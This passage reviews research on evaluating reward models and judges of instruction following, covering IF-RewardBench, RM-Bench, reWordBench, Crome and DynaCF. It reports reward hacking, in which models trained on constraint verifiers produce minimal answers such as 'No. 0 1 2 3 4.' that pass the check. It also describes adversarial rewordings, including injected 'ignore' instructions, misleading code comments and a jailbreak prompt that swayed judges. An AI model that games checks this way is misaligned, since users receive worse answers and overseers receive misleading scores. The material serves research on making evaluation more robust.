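Malik and colleagues took Precise IF's constraint types from IFBench, a test of how well language models follow instructions. Each type comes with a verifier, a short program that reads a response and returns pass or fail. For "answer without the letter u", the verifier only has to search for that letter. Another prompt is a request for the root meaning of "politics" with an emoji at the end of every sentence, for which a verifier has to split the response into sentences and check the end of each.

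A verifier of this kind doesn't take the question into account, so "Cats sleep a lot" passes the test for the letter u just as "Bees eat nectar and pollen" does. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found this failure in current models. Given only a request, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a substantial explanation that three language-model judges rated 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4." That passes the check, but the judges rated it 2.00.

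Among the frontier models that Yoon and colleagues compared, those that satisfied more constraints tended to answer the requests less well. Some loss of quality is acceptable under a constraint, since writing without a common letter is awkward. But every model answered well without the constraints, and the models with the highest pass rates lost the most quality when constraints were added.

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show what the program leaves out. For a given request and constraint,

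$$P(\text{response} \mid \text{request and constraint}) \;\propto\; P(\text{constraint met} \mid \text{request and response}) \times P(\text{response} \mid \text{request}).$$

Both factors on the right must be high for a response to be good. The verifier measures only the first, which is the probability that the response meets the constraint. The second is how likely the response is as an answer to the request alone. "No. 0 1 2 3 4." scores perfectly on the first and very low on the second.

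Training on the verifier's output makes the fault worse. Yoon and colleagues trained five models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, to pass such checks. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while average answer quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. They saw the same pattern in three pairs of published OLMo 3 models, where the versions trained with verifiable rewards satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers than the DPO versions they came from.

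Their remedy restores the second factor in a limited form. Simply rewarding likely text led the models to repeat phrases, which are easy to predict, so training instead adds a small bonus when a response passes at least one check and its likelihood, given the request alone, falls within a set range. The range runs from the likelihood of the starting model's own answer with the constraint to that of its answer without the constraint. Responses above the range get no reward at all. With this change, quality stayed at 4.59, but constraint satisfaction reached only 34.6%.

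For someone testing a reward model, the danger lies in the labels. An automatic procedure could mark "No. 0 1 2 3 4." as chosen and a full explanation containing six numbers as rejected. A reward model that preferred the explanation would lose a point, although many users would agree with it. Malik and colleagues guarded against this by checking each item by hand to make sure that meeting the constraint hadn't otherwise made the response worse. A larger test without that step would mix real failures with defensible choices. (A verifier can also misjudge the constraint itself, which is a separate source of wrong labels.)

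In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to constraints unrelated to the main task. Their benchmark tests language models by asking them to write documents from outlines, with separate constraints for each section. Some constraints concern form, such as using the word "tournament" at least three times, and others specify what the section must discuss. A document that meets every constraint on form but has no real content scores close to zero.

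A program can't tell whether a section covers the origins of the ice hockey championships, so the benchmark uses a language model to judge that. Using a judge instead of code lets a test cover more kinds of instructions, but someone then has to check the judge's accuracy. In a comparison with human labels, this judge scored 0.73 on F1, a measure of detection with a maximum of 1.

### How IF-RewardBench is built

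IF-RewardBench tests judges on instructions with several constraints, including many that code can't check. One such constraint is to put all adjectives that express feelings in bold. A program can find bold text but can't reliably identify those adjectives.

The benchmark has 842 instructions, with an average of 5.4 constraints each. 393 of the instructions are single requests, and 202 come at the end of longer conversations, where earlier constraints may still apply. The other 247 include a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from a product's developer. Wen and colleagues took the instructions from 14 existing benchmarks and from real use of chat models, and had a language model write another 100.

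As in Precise IF, all the responses to an instruction come from the same language model. Each instruction has eight responses, and the team used 16 models in all. They kept the 6,011 responses that appeared in at least one usable comparison.

Two people separately marked whether each response followed each constraint, and a third resolved disagreements. About a quarter of the instructions already had checking programs, which the team used for the first round of labels. The two annotators initially agreed on 92% of judgements, but much of that agreement would occur by chance because responses satisfied about three quarters of the constraints. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement.

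The next step turns these marks into preferences. Write $j_k(y)$ for the mark on constraint $k$, with 1 for followed and 0 for not followed. Response $y$ counts as better than response $z$ only if

$$j_k(y) \ge j_k(z) \text{ for every } k, \quad \text{and} \quad j_k(y) > j_k(z) \text{ for at least one } k.$$

One response Pareto-dominates another if it satisfies every constraint the other does and at least one more. Suppose an instruction asks for a poem with a title, fewer than 13 lines and no commas, and every response has 10 lines. A titled poem with commas beats an untitled one with commas, because it also satisfies the title constraint. But neither a titled poem with commas nor an untitled one without commas beats the other, because each satisfies a constraint that the other breaks. The benchmark doesn't label that pair, so nobody has to decide whether including a title matters more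 than avoiding commas.

Reviewers then checked each preference and removed doubtful ones. They looked for pairs in which both responses broke the same constraint to different degrees, and pairs in which the losing response was better in some other way, such as style. They kept only the preferences that two reviewers both accepted, which left 9,145 pairs (71%). The better response is the longer one in 49% of these, so favoring longer responses gives no advantage.

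### Kendall correlation and the main results

A judge has to rank all the responses to an instruction, and Kendall's correlation, written τ (tau), measures how well its ranking agrees with the labels. If the judge orders $C$ pairs correctly and $D$ pairs wrongly, and there are no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}, \qquad \text{so the share ordered correctly is } \frac{1 + \tau}{2}.$$

A judge that gets eight pairs right and two wrong has a correlation of 0.6. Guessing gives 0 on average, and a completely reversed ranking gives −1.

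Wen and colleagues tested 22 judges with and without a checklist. With a checklist, the judge receives the list of constraints and marks whether the response follows each one. The response's score is the share of constraints marked as followed. Without a checklist, the judge has to find the constraints in the instruction. In this setting, chat models compare responses two at a time, while scalar reward models score each response as usual. The table gives the average correlation for some of the judges, with the approximate share of pairs ordered correctly in brackets.

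| Judge | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.755 (88%) | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 (80%) | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 (79%) | 0.513 (76%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.519 (76%) | 0.456 (73%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 (70%) | 0.288 (64%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.238 (62%) | 0.054 (53%) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.133 (57%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | – | 0.124 (56%) |
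| RRM-32B | – | 0.072 (54%) |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | – | 0.040 (52%) |

The last four are dedicated reward models, and RRM-32B is a generative one. Every dedicated reward model in the study scored below 0.2, meaning it ordered fewer than 60% of pairs correctly.

Humans scored 0.755 and the Skywork model 0.133, but the humans had a checklist and Skywork did not. No human result without a checklist is available, so a fairer comparison is with Gemini 3 Flash, a strong chat model, without a checklist. It ordered about 76% of pairs correctly, against 57% for Skywork, the best reward model, which is still a gap of about 19 points.

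The percentages ignore ties, which matter more for judges with a checklist. A judge that marks five constraints can give only six different scores, so it often rates two responses equally. The benchmark uses a version of the correlation, τ_b, that allows for this. When the labels have no ties and the judge ties on $T$ pairs, it is

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D)(C + D + T)}}.$$

For example, if Gemini 3 Pro rated a tenth of the pairs as ties, its 0.609 would mean it got about 74% right and 16% wrong. Scalar reward models rarely give two responses exactly the same score, so the simple conversion works well for them.

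The Skywork model gets 88% on the adversarial LLMBar pairs but only about 57% here. The wrong response in LLMBar usually answers a different question, whereas both responses here come from the same model and address the same request, and the only relevant difference may be one broken constraint out of five. A reasonable preference for other qualities is unlikely to explain the reward models' low scores, since reviewers removed pairs in which the losing response was better in other ways.

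### When the system prompt and the user disagree

Most judges do far worse than guessing on one group of instructions, in which the system prompt and the user ask for incompatible things. The labels give priority to the system prompt. In one example, the system prompt requires a single sentence in double quotation marks, but the user asks why Algiers is the best place for a holiday and wants at least two sentences in single quotation marks.

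Skywork's correlation on this group is −0.489, so it orders only about 26% of pairs correctly. GLM-4.6, a large open chat model, does worse, at −0.568. Only Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini score above zero, at 0.161 and 0.211. As with Starling on the Neighbor pairs, such low scores point to a consistent preference for the wrong cue, here the user's latest request. GLM-4.6's written judgements, which give priority to the user's more specific instruction, confirm this. A developer who wants users to be able to override the system prompt's formatting might agree with those judgements.

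The conflicts come from 50 of the 247 instructions with system prompts. Wen and colleagues conclude that system prompts make judging harder when there is no checklist, but these 50 may account for most of the effect. If each instruction has equal weight, removing the 50 would raise GLM-4.6's correlation on system prompts from 0.189 to about 0.38, slightly above its 0.359 on single requests. Gemini 3 Flash's correlation would rise from 0.489 to about 0.57, close to its 0.589 on single requests.

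The reward models would still perform poorly if these were removed. Skywork's overall correlation would rise from 0.133 to about 0.18, which corresponds to ranking about 59% of pairs correctly.

### Missed violations

Even with a checklist, judges often overlook broken constraints. Wen and colleagues measured this with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged violations that are real) and recall (the share of real violations that the judge flags):

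$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

If a response breaks 25 of 100 constraints and a judge flags 20 as broken, 15 of them correctly, the judge's precision is 75% and its recall is 60%, so its F1 for violations is 0.67. Its F1 for satisfied constraints is 0.90, even though it missed 10 of the 25 violations.

Gemini 3 Pro's results are close to those in this example, at 0.68 for violations and 0.91 for satisfied constraints. Humans scored 0.74 and 0.92. Among open models, GLM-4.6 scored 0.53 for violations and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct only 0.15.

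The score on satisfied constraints is a poor guide to a judge's accuracy because most constraints are satisfied. A judge that marked every constraint as satisfied would score about 0.85 on this measure and zero on violations. Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct scored 0.84, no better than such a judge, so testers always need the score on violations too.

Judges did best on numerical and format constraints, such as a word limit or a bulleted list. They did worst, and fell furthest behind humans, on style constraints and on situation constraints (such as playing a role convincingly). A yes-or-no mark may not suit these constraints well, since a response can be partly in character.

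How constraints combine also matters. A sequence of tasks, each with its own constraints, was harder for judges to check than a list of constraints that apply together. Conditional instructions were also harder, such as describing a painting in English if it contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The judge has to work out which branch applies before checking the response.

Reward models got worse at ranking responses as the number of constraints grew and in conversations of four or more turns. Responses from stronger language models were harder to rank, probably because they contain fewer violations and differ less from one another. A reward model tested on a weak model's responses will therefore probably do worse on those of a stronger policy.

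### Scoring one constraint at a time

A preference label records which of two responses is better, but not which constraint made the difference. In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge each constraint separately. To build the training data, they added up to five constraints to an instruction, one at a time, and had a language model respond at each stage. For each constraint, they used the response written after it was added as a positive example and the response from the stage before as a negative one.

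This method requires no human labels, but some responses must be wrongly labeled as negatives. If the model wrote "Bees eat nectar and pollen" before the constraint "answer without the letter u" was added, the response would count as a violation even though it contains no u. Such errors seem to be few. On 50 sets of responses, human rankings had a correlation of 0.94 with the order in which the constraints were added.

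Ren and colleagues compared their constraint-by-constraint reward model with a conventional one trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. Both models had 7 billion parameters, and both ranked responses that satisfied from one to all of the constraints in an instruction. With four constraints, the correlation with human rankings was 0.627 for the constraint-by-constraint model and 0.593 for the conventional one. With five, the correlations were 0.612 and 0.488, which means the models ordered about 81% and 74% of pairs the same way humans did.

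Each comparison used only 50 instructions, so the small gap at four constraints could easily be due to chance. The wider gap at five is better evidence that a single overall score reflects constraints less accurately as their number grows. These correlations are much higher than the reward models' correlations on IF-RewardBench, but the task was easier because many of the pairs differed by two or more constraints.

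QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model that wrote out its judgements, reached 0.780 with four constraints and 0.748 with five when it judged them one by one. It took 25 to 37 seconds per instruction, while the constraint-by-constraint model took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. Ren and colleagues still used code to check constraints that a program can verify when they trained language models. Relying on the learned model alone lowered the trained model's score on IFEval, a test made up of such constraints, by 4.2 points.

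## Checking for reliance on style and wording

Starling-RM-34B appeared to favor polished writing on LLMBar's Neighbor pairs, where the wrong answer is more polished than the right one. Testers can build similar pairs in mathematics and code by rewriting correct and wrong answers in several styles. They can also reword both answers without changing their meaning, which should leave the scores about the same, or remove the problem statement, which should change them.

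### Three styles, nine comparisons

*RM-Bench* starts with a correct and a wrong answer to each prompt. In mathematics (529 prompts) and code (228), both come from the same language model, GPT-4o, and an automatic check identifies the correct one. GPT-4o's answers tend to be long and formatted in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type. The team had GPT-4o remove the Markdown from both answers and then summarise the plain versions. Each prompt therefore has three correct and three wrong answers: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown.

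Pairing every correct answer with every wrong one gives nine comparisons. The scores in the grid below come from an imaginary reward model that gives every answer 1.7 points, then adds 0.3 if it is correct, 0.6 if it is detailed and another 0.5 if it uses Markdown.

| Correct answer | Against concise wrong answer (1.7) | Against detailed wrong answer (2.3) | Against wrong answer with Markdown (2.8) |
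|---|---|---|---|
| Concise (2.0) | Normal: ranked correctly | Hard: reversed | Hard: reversed |
| Detailed (2.6) | Easy: ranked correctly | Normal: ranked correctly | Hard: reversed |
| Detailed with Markdown (3.1) | Easy: ranked correctly | Easy: ranked correctly | Normal: ranked correctly |

Normal accuracy is the average over the diagonal, where both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy is the average over the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct answer is more detailed or better formatted. Hard accuracy is the average over the three cells above the diagonal, where the wrong answer is more detailed or better formatted.

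The imaginary model gets 100% on easy and normal comparisons, 0% on hard ones and 67% overall. It always scores the correct answer higher when both answers have the same style. But in best-of-N sampling it would still return a well-formatted wrong answer instead of a plain correct one, because detail and formatting each add more to its score than correctness does.

A real reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, showed the same pattern on a question about Schrödinger's cat. A correct sentence saying that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong, and it scored 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

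### How far hard accuracy fell

*RM-Bench* tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. The table gives some of their scores in percent.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Hard, mathematics only | Hard, code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.0 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 43.0 | 48.5 |
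| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 82.6 | 71.6 | 50.7 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 60.0 | 42.5 |

The Skywork model had the highest overall average, 70.1%. The paper's abstract quotes the model's hard accuracy as 46.6%, but this average across four areas understates the problem for most tasks. In safety, the model's hard accuracy was about 93%, probably because a refusal and a harmful answer are easy to tell apart in any style. Across chat, mathematics and code, its hard accuracy averaged 31%.

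Style had almost no effect on InternLM2-20B-Reward's accuracy in mathematics but a large effect in chat. In mathematics, the model scored 65% on easy comparisons, 68% on normal ones and 67% on hard ones. In chat, its accuracy fell from 92% on easy comparisons to 24% on hard ones. Testing a reward model for style bias in one subject therefore doesn't establish whether it is biased in another.

A reward model can also score well on hard comparisons without having good judgement. One trained on a preference dataset called Nectar got 64% on hard mathematics comparisons but only 48% on normal ones and 32% on easy ones. It did no better than chance when the two answers had the same style, and it scored above 50% on hard comparisons only because it favoured plain, short answers. SOLAR, a chat model scored through its implicit reward, also favours such answers, but it has some ability to detect mistakes.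 Normal accuracy shows how well a model detects mistakes, and the gap between easy and hard accuracy shows how much style affects its choices and which style it favours.

Much of that gap seems to come from the training data. *RM-Bench* includes four reward models of the same size and family, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different dataset. The one trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on chat answers, scored 87.0% on easy comparisons and 15.5% on hard ones. The one trained on HH-RLHF scored 69.2% and 49.7%.

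DPO models trained on the same four datasets were 2 to 5 points more accurate overall than the scalar models, although the DPO model trained on Nectar had a much larger style gap than the scalar model trained on it. Scoring the DPO models without their reference model lowered their accuracy by 6 to 14 points, in some cases to below 50%.

Code is hard for reward models partly because mistakes can look reasonable. One task asks for a function that rounds a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero, so 14.5 should give 15. The wrong answer calls Python's built-in rounding function, which turns 14.5 into 14. The detailed version of this answer also includes the false claim that the function rounds halves away from zero. Rejecting the answer requires knowledge of how Python rounds, and a confidently worded explanation may well raise its score.

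More recently trained reward models still score much lower on hard comparisons than on easy ones. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained scalar reward models from two Qwen3 language models with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 91.3% on easy comparisons, 74.4% on normal ones and 41.3% on hard ones. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 90.3%, 76.6% and 49.8%. Both are small research models trained on a single dataset, so their scores show what ordinary training produces in 2026, not the best a current reward model can do.

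The grid covers only length and Markdown. In code, one reward model strongly preferred answers with no explanation at all, which the three styles don't test. Lengths also match less well in chat than in mathematics. Detailed wrong answers in chat average 406 tokens and detailed correct ones 351, so a preference for length can lower normal accuracy there as well as hard accuracy. (Later work disputes some of the benchmark's labels, which affects how high any score could go.)

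### Changing the wording and keeping the meaning

A reward model's bias may depend on details much smaller than overall style. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to RewardBench pairs and measured how often reward models still ranked the chosen response higher. Most transformations change both responses in the same way, so the better response should still rank higher even if the text becomes uglier. The tests covered seven scalar and three generative reward models, all from the top of RewardBench's leaderboard in December 2024.

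There are three kinds of transformation:

- **Controlled changes** follow a fixed template. They include adding quotation marks, putting spaces around punctuation, appending a meaningless phrase such as "and true is true", encoding the prompt in a simple cipher, and inserting the chosen response into the prompt with an instruction to ignore it.
- **Naturalistic changes** imitate everyday noise, such as paraphrases, typing errors, missing words, and text translated into Spanish and back.
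- **Targeted changes** apply to one subject. They alter the layout of Python programs, the format of mathematics answers, or the prompts in safety pairs.

Among the controlled changes, extra quotation marks and spaces had almost no effect, but putting the chosen response in the prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 17 points across the ten models. This change may have made it unclear which text the models were meant to score.

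Paraphrasing lowered most models' accuracy by 8 to 16 points. This drop is harder to dismiss because users and language models vary their wording all the time. Some of it may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning, since a language model wrote them and the team checked only a small number by hand. Typing errors usually lowered accuracy by 10 points or less. Replacing letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "е" for a Latin one, lowered it by 20 to 39 points for most models. Readers can't see these replacements, but they give the model quite different tokens.

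The results for mathematics and code vary even more. The table averages the accuracy of all ten models, in percent.

| Change | Before | After | Lowest model after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: swap the format of the two final answers | 89 | 79 | 53 |
| Code: rename variables and remove spare whitespace | 91 | 86 | 62 |
| Code: add the comment "bad" to every line of both programs | 91 | 89 | 60 |
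| Code: add "bad" to the correct program and "good" to the wrong one | 91 | 32 | 10 |
| Code: append the other program after each program's end | 91 | 43 | 13 |

The mathematics change uses another flaw in RewardBench's pairs, besides the difference in authorship. Every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command, while every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. After Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of an updated Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B fell from 95% to 73%, while InternLM2-20B-Reward's barely changed, from 94% to 95%. On *RM-Bench*, style also had a large effect on the Skywork family's mathematics scores and almost none on the InternLM2 family's. Skywork therefore relied more than InternLM2 on presentation in mathematics in two tests with different problems and different cues.

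Misleading comments caused the largest falls in the table, though they are an extreme case. They don't affect what a program does, but a reward model may treat them as an assessment of the code. Marking both programs "bad" had little effect, so the contrast between "good" and "bad" must have caused most of the fall, rather than the mere presence of added comments.

Appending the other program is a cleaner test. Each response then contains both programs, but only the first one runs, because it ends by returning a result. A reward model that ignored their order would get about 50%. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B got 13% and the Skywork model got 15%, close to what they would get by scoring only the second program. They seem to score the last program in the response, regardless of which one runs. Both results come from only 164 Python tasks, but the margin of error is at most 6 points.

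The three generative reward models were also affected, scoring 21%, 42% and 63% on the programs with misleading comments. One of them, Self-taught-evaluator-llama3.1-70B, fell from 91% to 8% on safety pairs when the prompt included text designed to make a chatbot answer harmful requests.

The results for QRM-Llama3.1-8B, a scalar model, look suspicious. It scored only 55% on the original mathematics pairs, surprisingly low for a model near the top of the leaderboard, and its accuracy rose under many of the transformations. A fault in how the team ran the model could explain both.

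The transformations also reorder the models. The scalar model with the highest accuracy beforehand lost first place after 18 of the 28 transformations. A transformation that leaves the ranking intact can still change the scores substantially, which matters in RLHF.

### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues also tried to correct the problem by training a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases. Their training data has a human rating $s$ for each response $y$, and a language model wrote a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ of every response. The training minimises the average of

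$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2.$$

The first term keeps the score close to the human rating. The second penalises any difference between the scores of the response and its paraphrase, with a weight $\alpha$ of 10 in most experiments. Suppose the rating is 3, the response scores 3.2 and the paraphrase scores 2.7. The first term is 0.04 and the second is 10 × 0.25, or 2.5, so training would mostly bring the two scores together. Without the first term, the network could minimise the second by giving every response the same score.

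Results on the RewardBench sections, before and after the transformations, are in percent:

| Section | Standard: original | Standard: transformed | Paraphrase-trained: original | Paraphrase-trained: transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The paper reports that the method roughly halves the drop in accuracy on Chat Hard, from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but over half of that reduction comes from lower accuracy on the original pairs. In Safety, the drop shrank even though accuracy on the transformed pairs fell.

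Accuracy on the transformed pairs is a better measure of the benefit. The method gained 3.2 points on Reasoning for those pairs but lost 1.7 points on the original pairs. Adding the paraphrases to the training data as extra rated examples, without the explicit penalty, gained 1.1 points, so the penalty does help. The gain is encouraging because the training data contained open-ended conversations and no dedicated mathematics or code.

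### Deleting or changing the problem

A reward model that ignores cosmetic changes should still respond to changes that affect correctness. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested this on four reward models trained to predict whether a mathematics solution is correct. In some tests they kept the solution and deleted the problem, replaced it with an unrelated one, or changed its numbers at random. In others they kept the problem and cut the first half of the solution's steps, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

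Deleting the problem changed the scores least. Removing every step had a large effect, and so did changing the numbers, especially on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The paper concludes that reward models' scores depend mainly on whether a solution is coherent and little on understanding the problem.

The team also used the altered inputs for best-of-N sampling. In the table's first set of results, a reward model that scores whole answers ranked solutions from Llama 3.2 1B. In the second, a small reward model that scores steps ranked solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 mathematics model. Each figure is the percentage of selected solutions that were correct, averaged over four mathematics test sets.

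| What the reward model saw | Llama solutions, best of 8 | Qwen solutions, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection by a reward model | 24.8 | 64.4 |
| Problem and full solution | 35.2 | 66.5 |
| Full solution without the problem | 32.2 | 66.1 |
| Full solution with an unrelated problem | 24.0 | 65.4 |
| Problem and second half of the solution | 32.2 | 65.5 |
| Problem and first half of the solution | 32.6 | 64.6 |

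We can't conclude much from the Qwen results, because selection improved accuracy by only 2.1 points to begin with. With the Llama solutions, selection added 10.4 points when the reward model saw the problem and 7.4 points, about 70% as much, when it didn't.

A reward model may use the problem when it has one and still rank the candidates the same way after the problem is deleted. In best-of-N sampling, all the candidates answer the same problem, so deleting it removes the same information from each input. If the deletion lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change.

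Most solutions also restate the problem. A typical one begins by stating that the goal is to find the domain of a given function, then writes out the function. A reward model can infer the missing question from that sentence and check the algebra. Many errors, such as 3 × 12 = 38, are also visible without the question. But a solution based on a misread question may be sound as an answer to the misread version. An average over all solutions mixes these cases, so it doesn't show whether the model would catch a misreading.

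Replacing the problem with an unrelated one removed the whole benefit of selection for the Llama solutions. This is evidence against the claim that reward models make little use of the question. If the model didn't use the problem, replacing it would have had no more effect than deleting it. Selection by a perfect checker would also lose its whole benefit. Given a problem about trains and eight solutions about apples, the checker would mark them all wrong and have no basis for choosing among them.

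The effect of changed numbers has a similar explanation. If the 12 apples in a problem become 37, the old solution is now wrong and its score should fall. Xu and colleagues treat this sensitivity as reliance on consistency, but a correct solution has to match the numbers in the problem.

The paper's concern is still reasonable. LeVine and colleagues found that a reward model kept some of its accuracy on summaries when the prompts were random. In *reWordBench*, six of the seven scalar models still ranked 60% to 68% of pairs correctly when the prompt was written in a cipher. The models may have decoded some of the prompts, which explained the cipher, but they more likely relied on the responses alone.

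A better test uses two versions of a problem that differ in one number, with a correct solution to each. For example, a train travels at 60 km/h for 3 hours in one version and 4 hours in the other, so the answers are 180 km and 240 km. The tester scores both solutions under both versions. A reward model whose scores don't depend on the problem gives each solution the same score both times. It therefore ranks the solutions correctly under one version and wrongly under the other, for an accuracy of exactly 50%, however good the solutions look. Scoring LLMBar's responses under the neighbouring instruction applies the same idea.

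A model could pass this test by matching the numbers in the text without checking the reasoning, so the test set should also include solutions that use the right numbers but contain a mistake later.

The results of cutting steps are harder to interpret. Keeping only the first half of the Llama solutions worked about as well as keeping only the second half, and both gave about the same result as deleting the problem. A solution that stops halfway has no final answer, and one that starts halfway uses quantities that haven't been explained, so a careful judge would also become less certain. The drop shows that the reward model uses the steps, but it doesn't show whether the model checks them.

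### Teaching a reward model which changes matter

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds training pairs that teach a reward model what should change the score, since paraphrases teach it only what to ignore. In the paper's method, Crome, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse while changing as little else as possible. For example, it might change water's boiling point at sea level from 100°C to 90°C, and the original answer is labelled as better.

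Crome also takes pairs of answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is relevant any more, so the training labels them as tied. For a tied pair whose scores differ by $\Delta$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is smallest when the scores are equal. It is 0.69 for a gap of 0 and 1.13 for a gap of 2. If the model had preferred one of the answers for its length or layout, that preference now costs it something. These pairs also discourage the model from judging answers without regard to the question, and they don't require anyone to list the possible style biases in advance.

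In one set of experiments, the team trained Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, to compare two answers directly, and used a larger open model to write the extra pairs. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% with ordinary training to 85.2% with Crome, and accuracy on the transformed pairs rose from 60.0% to 67.9%. reWordBench had not been released, so the team built its own version for the transformed test, with 23 transformations instead of 28, and the scores aren't comparable with the original ones.

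Crome's lead is smaller against RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers to other questions. RRM scored 82.5% on the original pairs and 64.7% on the transformed ones, a drop of 17.9 points, while Crome's drop was 17.3. Most of Crome's advantage over RRM therefore comes from higher overall accuracy, and Crome is only slightly more resistant to rewording.

For scalar models built on Gemma-2-9B, Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench's Reasoning section from 91.2% to 95.7%, but Chat fell by 1 point, and Chat Hard was 3 points lower than with RRM. Crome also needs a capable language model to write the extra training pairs. If that model worsens an answer in an unintended way, the reward model learns from a muddled example. Srivastava and colleagues tried several ways of creating tied pairs, and adding them always worked better than using only the improved and worsened answers.

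### Giving suspect pairs less weight

DynaCF changes how much each preference pair counts in training without changing its label. It uses simple rules to remove surface features such as formatting, wordiness or stock phrases from the chosen response while keeping its content. During training, the current reward model scores the original and altered versions. If the chosen response's lead over the rejected one changes a lot, DynaCF gives the pair less weight, on the grounds that the model is probably learning a shortcut from it.

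Each pair's weight is 1 minus a sensitivity score, with a minimum of 0.1. Sensitivity is the average change in the chosen response's lead, plus a penalty for each altered version that makes the chosen response lose. If removing the formatting cuts the lead from 1.2 points to 0.8, the change is 0.4 and the pair gets a weight of 0.6. If the lead fell to −0.1 instead, the change alone would be 1.3 and the pair would get the minimum weight.

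The method raised the 4-billion-parameter model's hard accuracy on RM-Bench from 41.3% to 50.0%, while easy accuracy stayed at about 91%. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's hard accuracy from 49.8% to 54.4%. Scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 also rose slightly.

The improvement was smaller on reasoning tasks. The smaller model gained 5.7 points on chat and 8.2 on safety, averaged over all three difficulty levels, but only 1.9 on mathematics and 0.8 on code. The larger model gained 1.2 points on mathematics and 1.8 on code. The rules may remove fewer surface features from a proof or a program than from a chat answer, because an altered version has to keep key elements such as the numbers.

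When the team calculated the weights only once, before training, hard accuracy fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. An untrained reward model hasn't learned any shortcuts yet, so its sensitivity is a poor guide to which pairs will lead it to learn them. Updating the weights throughout training worked best, but it requires scoring extra versions of the responses many times.

### Separate scores for correctness and length

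Another approach is to split the judgement into several scores, so that a developer can ignore the ones that reflect style. Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward gives separate scores for correctness, verbosity and other qualities. Ideally, a longer version of an answer would score higher on verbosity and the same on correctness.

*RM-Bench* plotted Nemotron's two scores for correct and wrong answers. The correctness score separated them clearly only in safety. In mathematics and code, the correct and wrong answers overlapped heavily, so the score was little help in identifying the correct ones. Nemotron still had the highest hard accuracy of the ten models with the best overall averages, but it is also far larger than most of them, so the separate scores may not be the reason.

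### Comparing the gains and costs

The remedies were tested with different language models and training data, so the table compares each one with ordinary training in the same experiment. Scores are in percent.

| Remedy | Test of style or wording | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| Similar scores for paraphrases | Transformed Reasoning pairs: 65.9 to 69.1 | RewardBench Reasoning: 86.6 to 84.9 |
| Crome | Reconstructed reWordBench: 60.0 to 67.9 | RewardBench: 80.6 to 85.2 |
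| DynaCF, 4 billion parameters | RM-Bench hard: 41.3 to 50.0 | RewardBench: 83.2 to 85.5 |
| DynaCF, 8 billion parameters | RM-Bench hard: 49.8 to 54.4 | RewardBench: 86.9 to 87.5 |

Crome and DynaCF look better than paraphrase training because they improve results on both kinds of test. But the ordinary tests also contain surface cues, such as the boxed answers in RewardBench's mathematics pairs. A reward model that stops using such a cue could lose a little accuracy on RewardBench without getting any worse at mathematics.

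None of the remedies comes close to removing the bias. Even with DynaCF, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 36 points lower on hard comparisons than on easy ones. A larger base model may help as much as any of these methods. With ordinary training, going from 4 to 8 billion parameters raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 8.5 points, almost exactly as much as DynaCF added to the 4-billion-parameter model.

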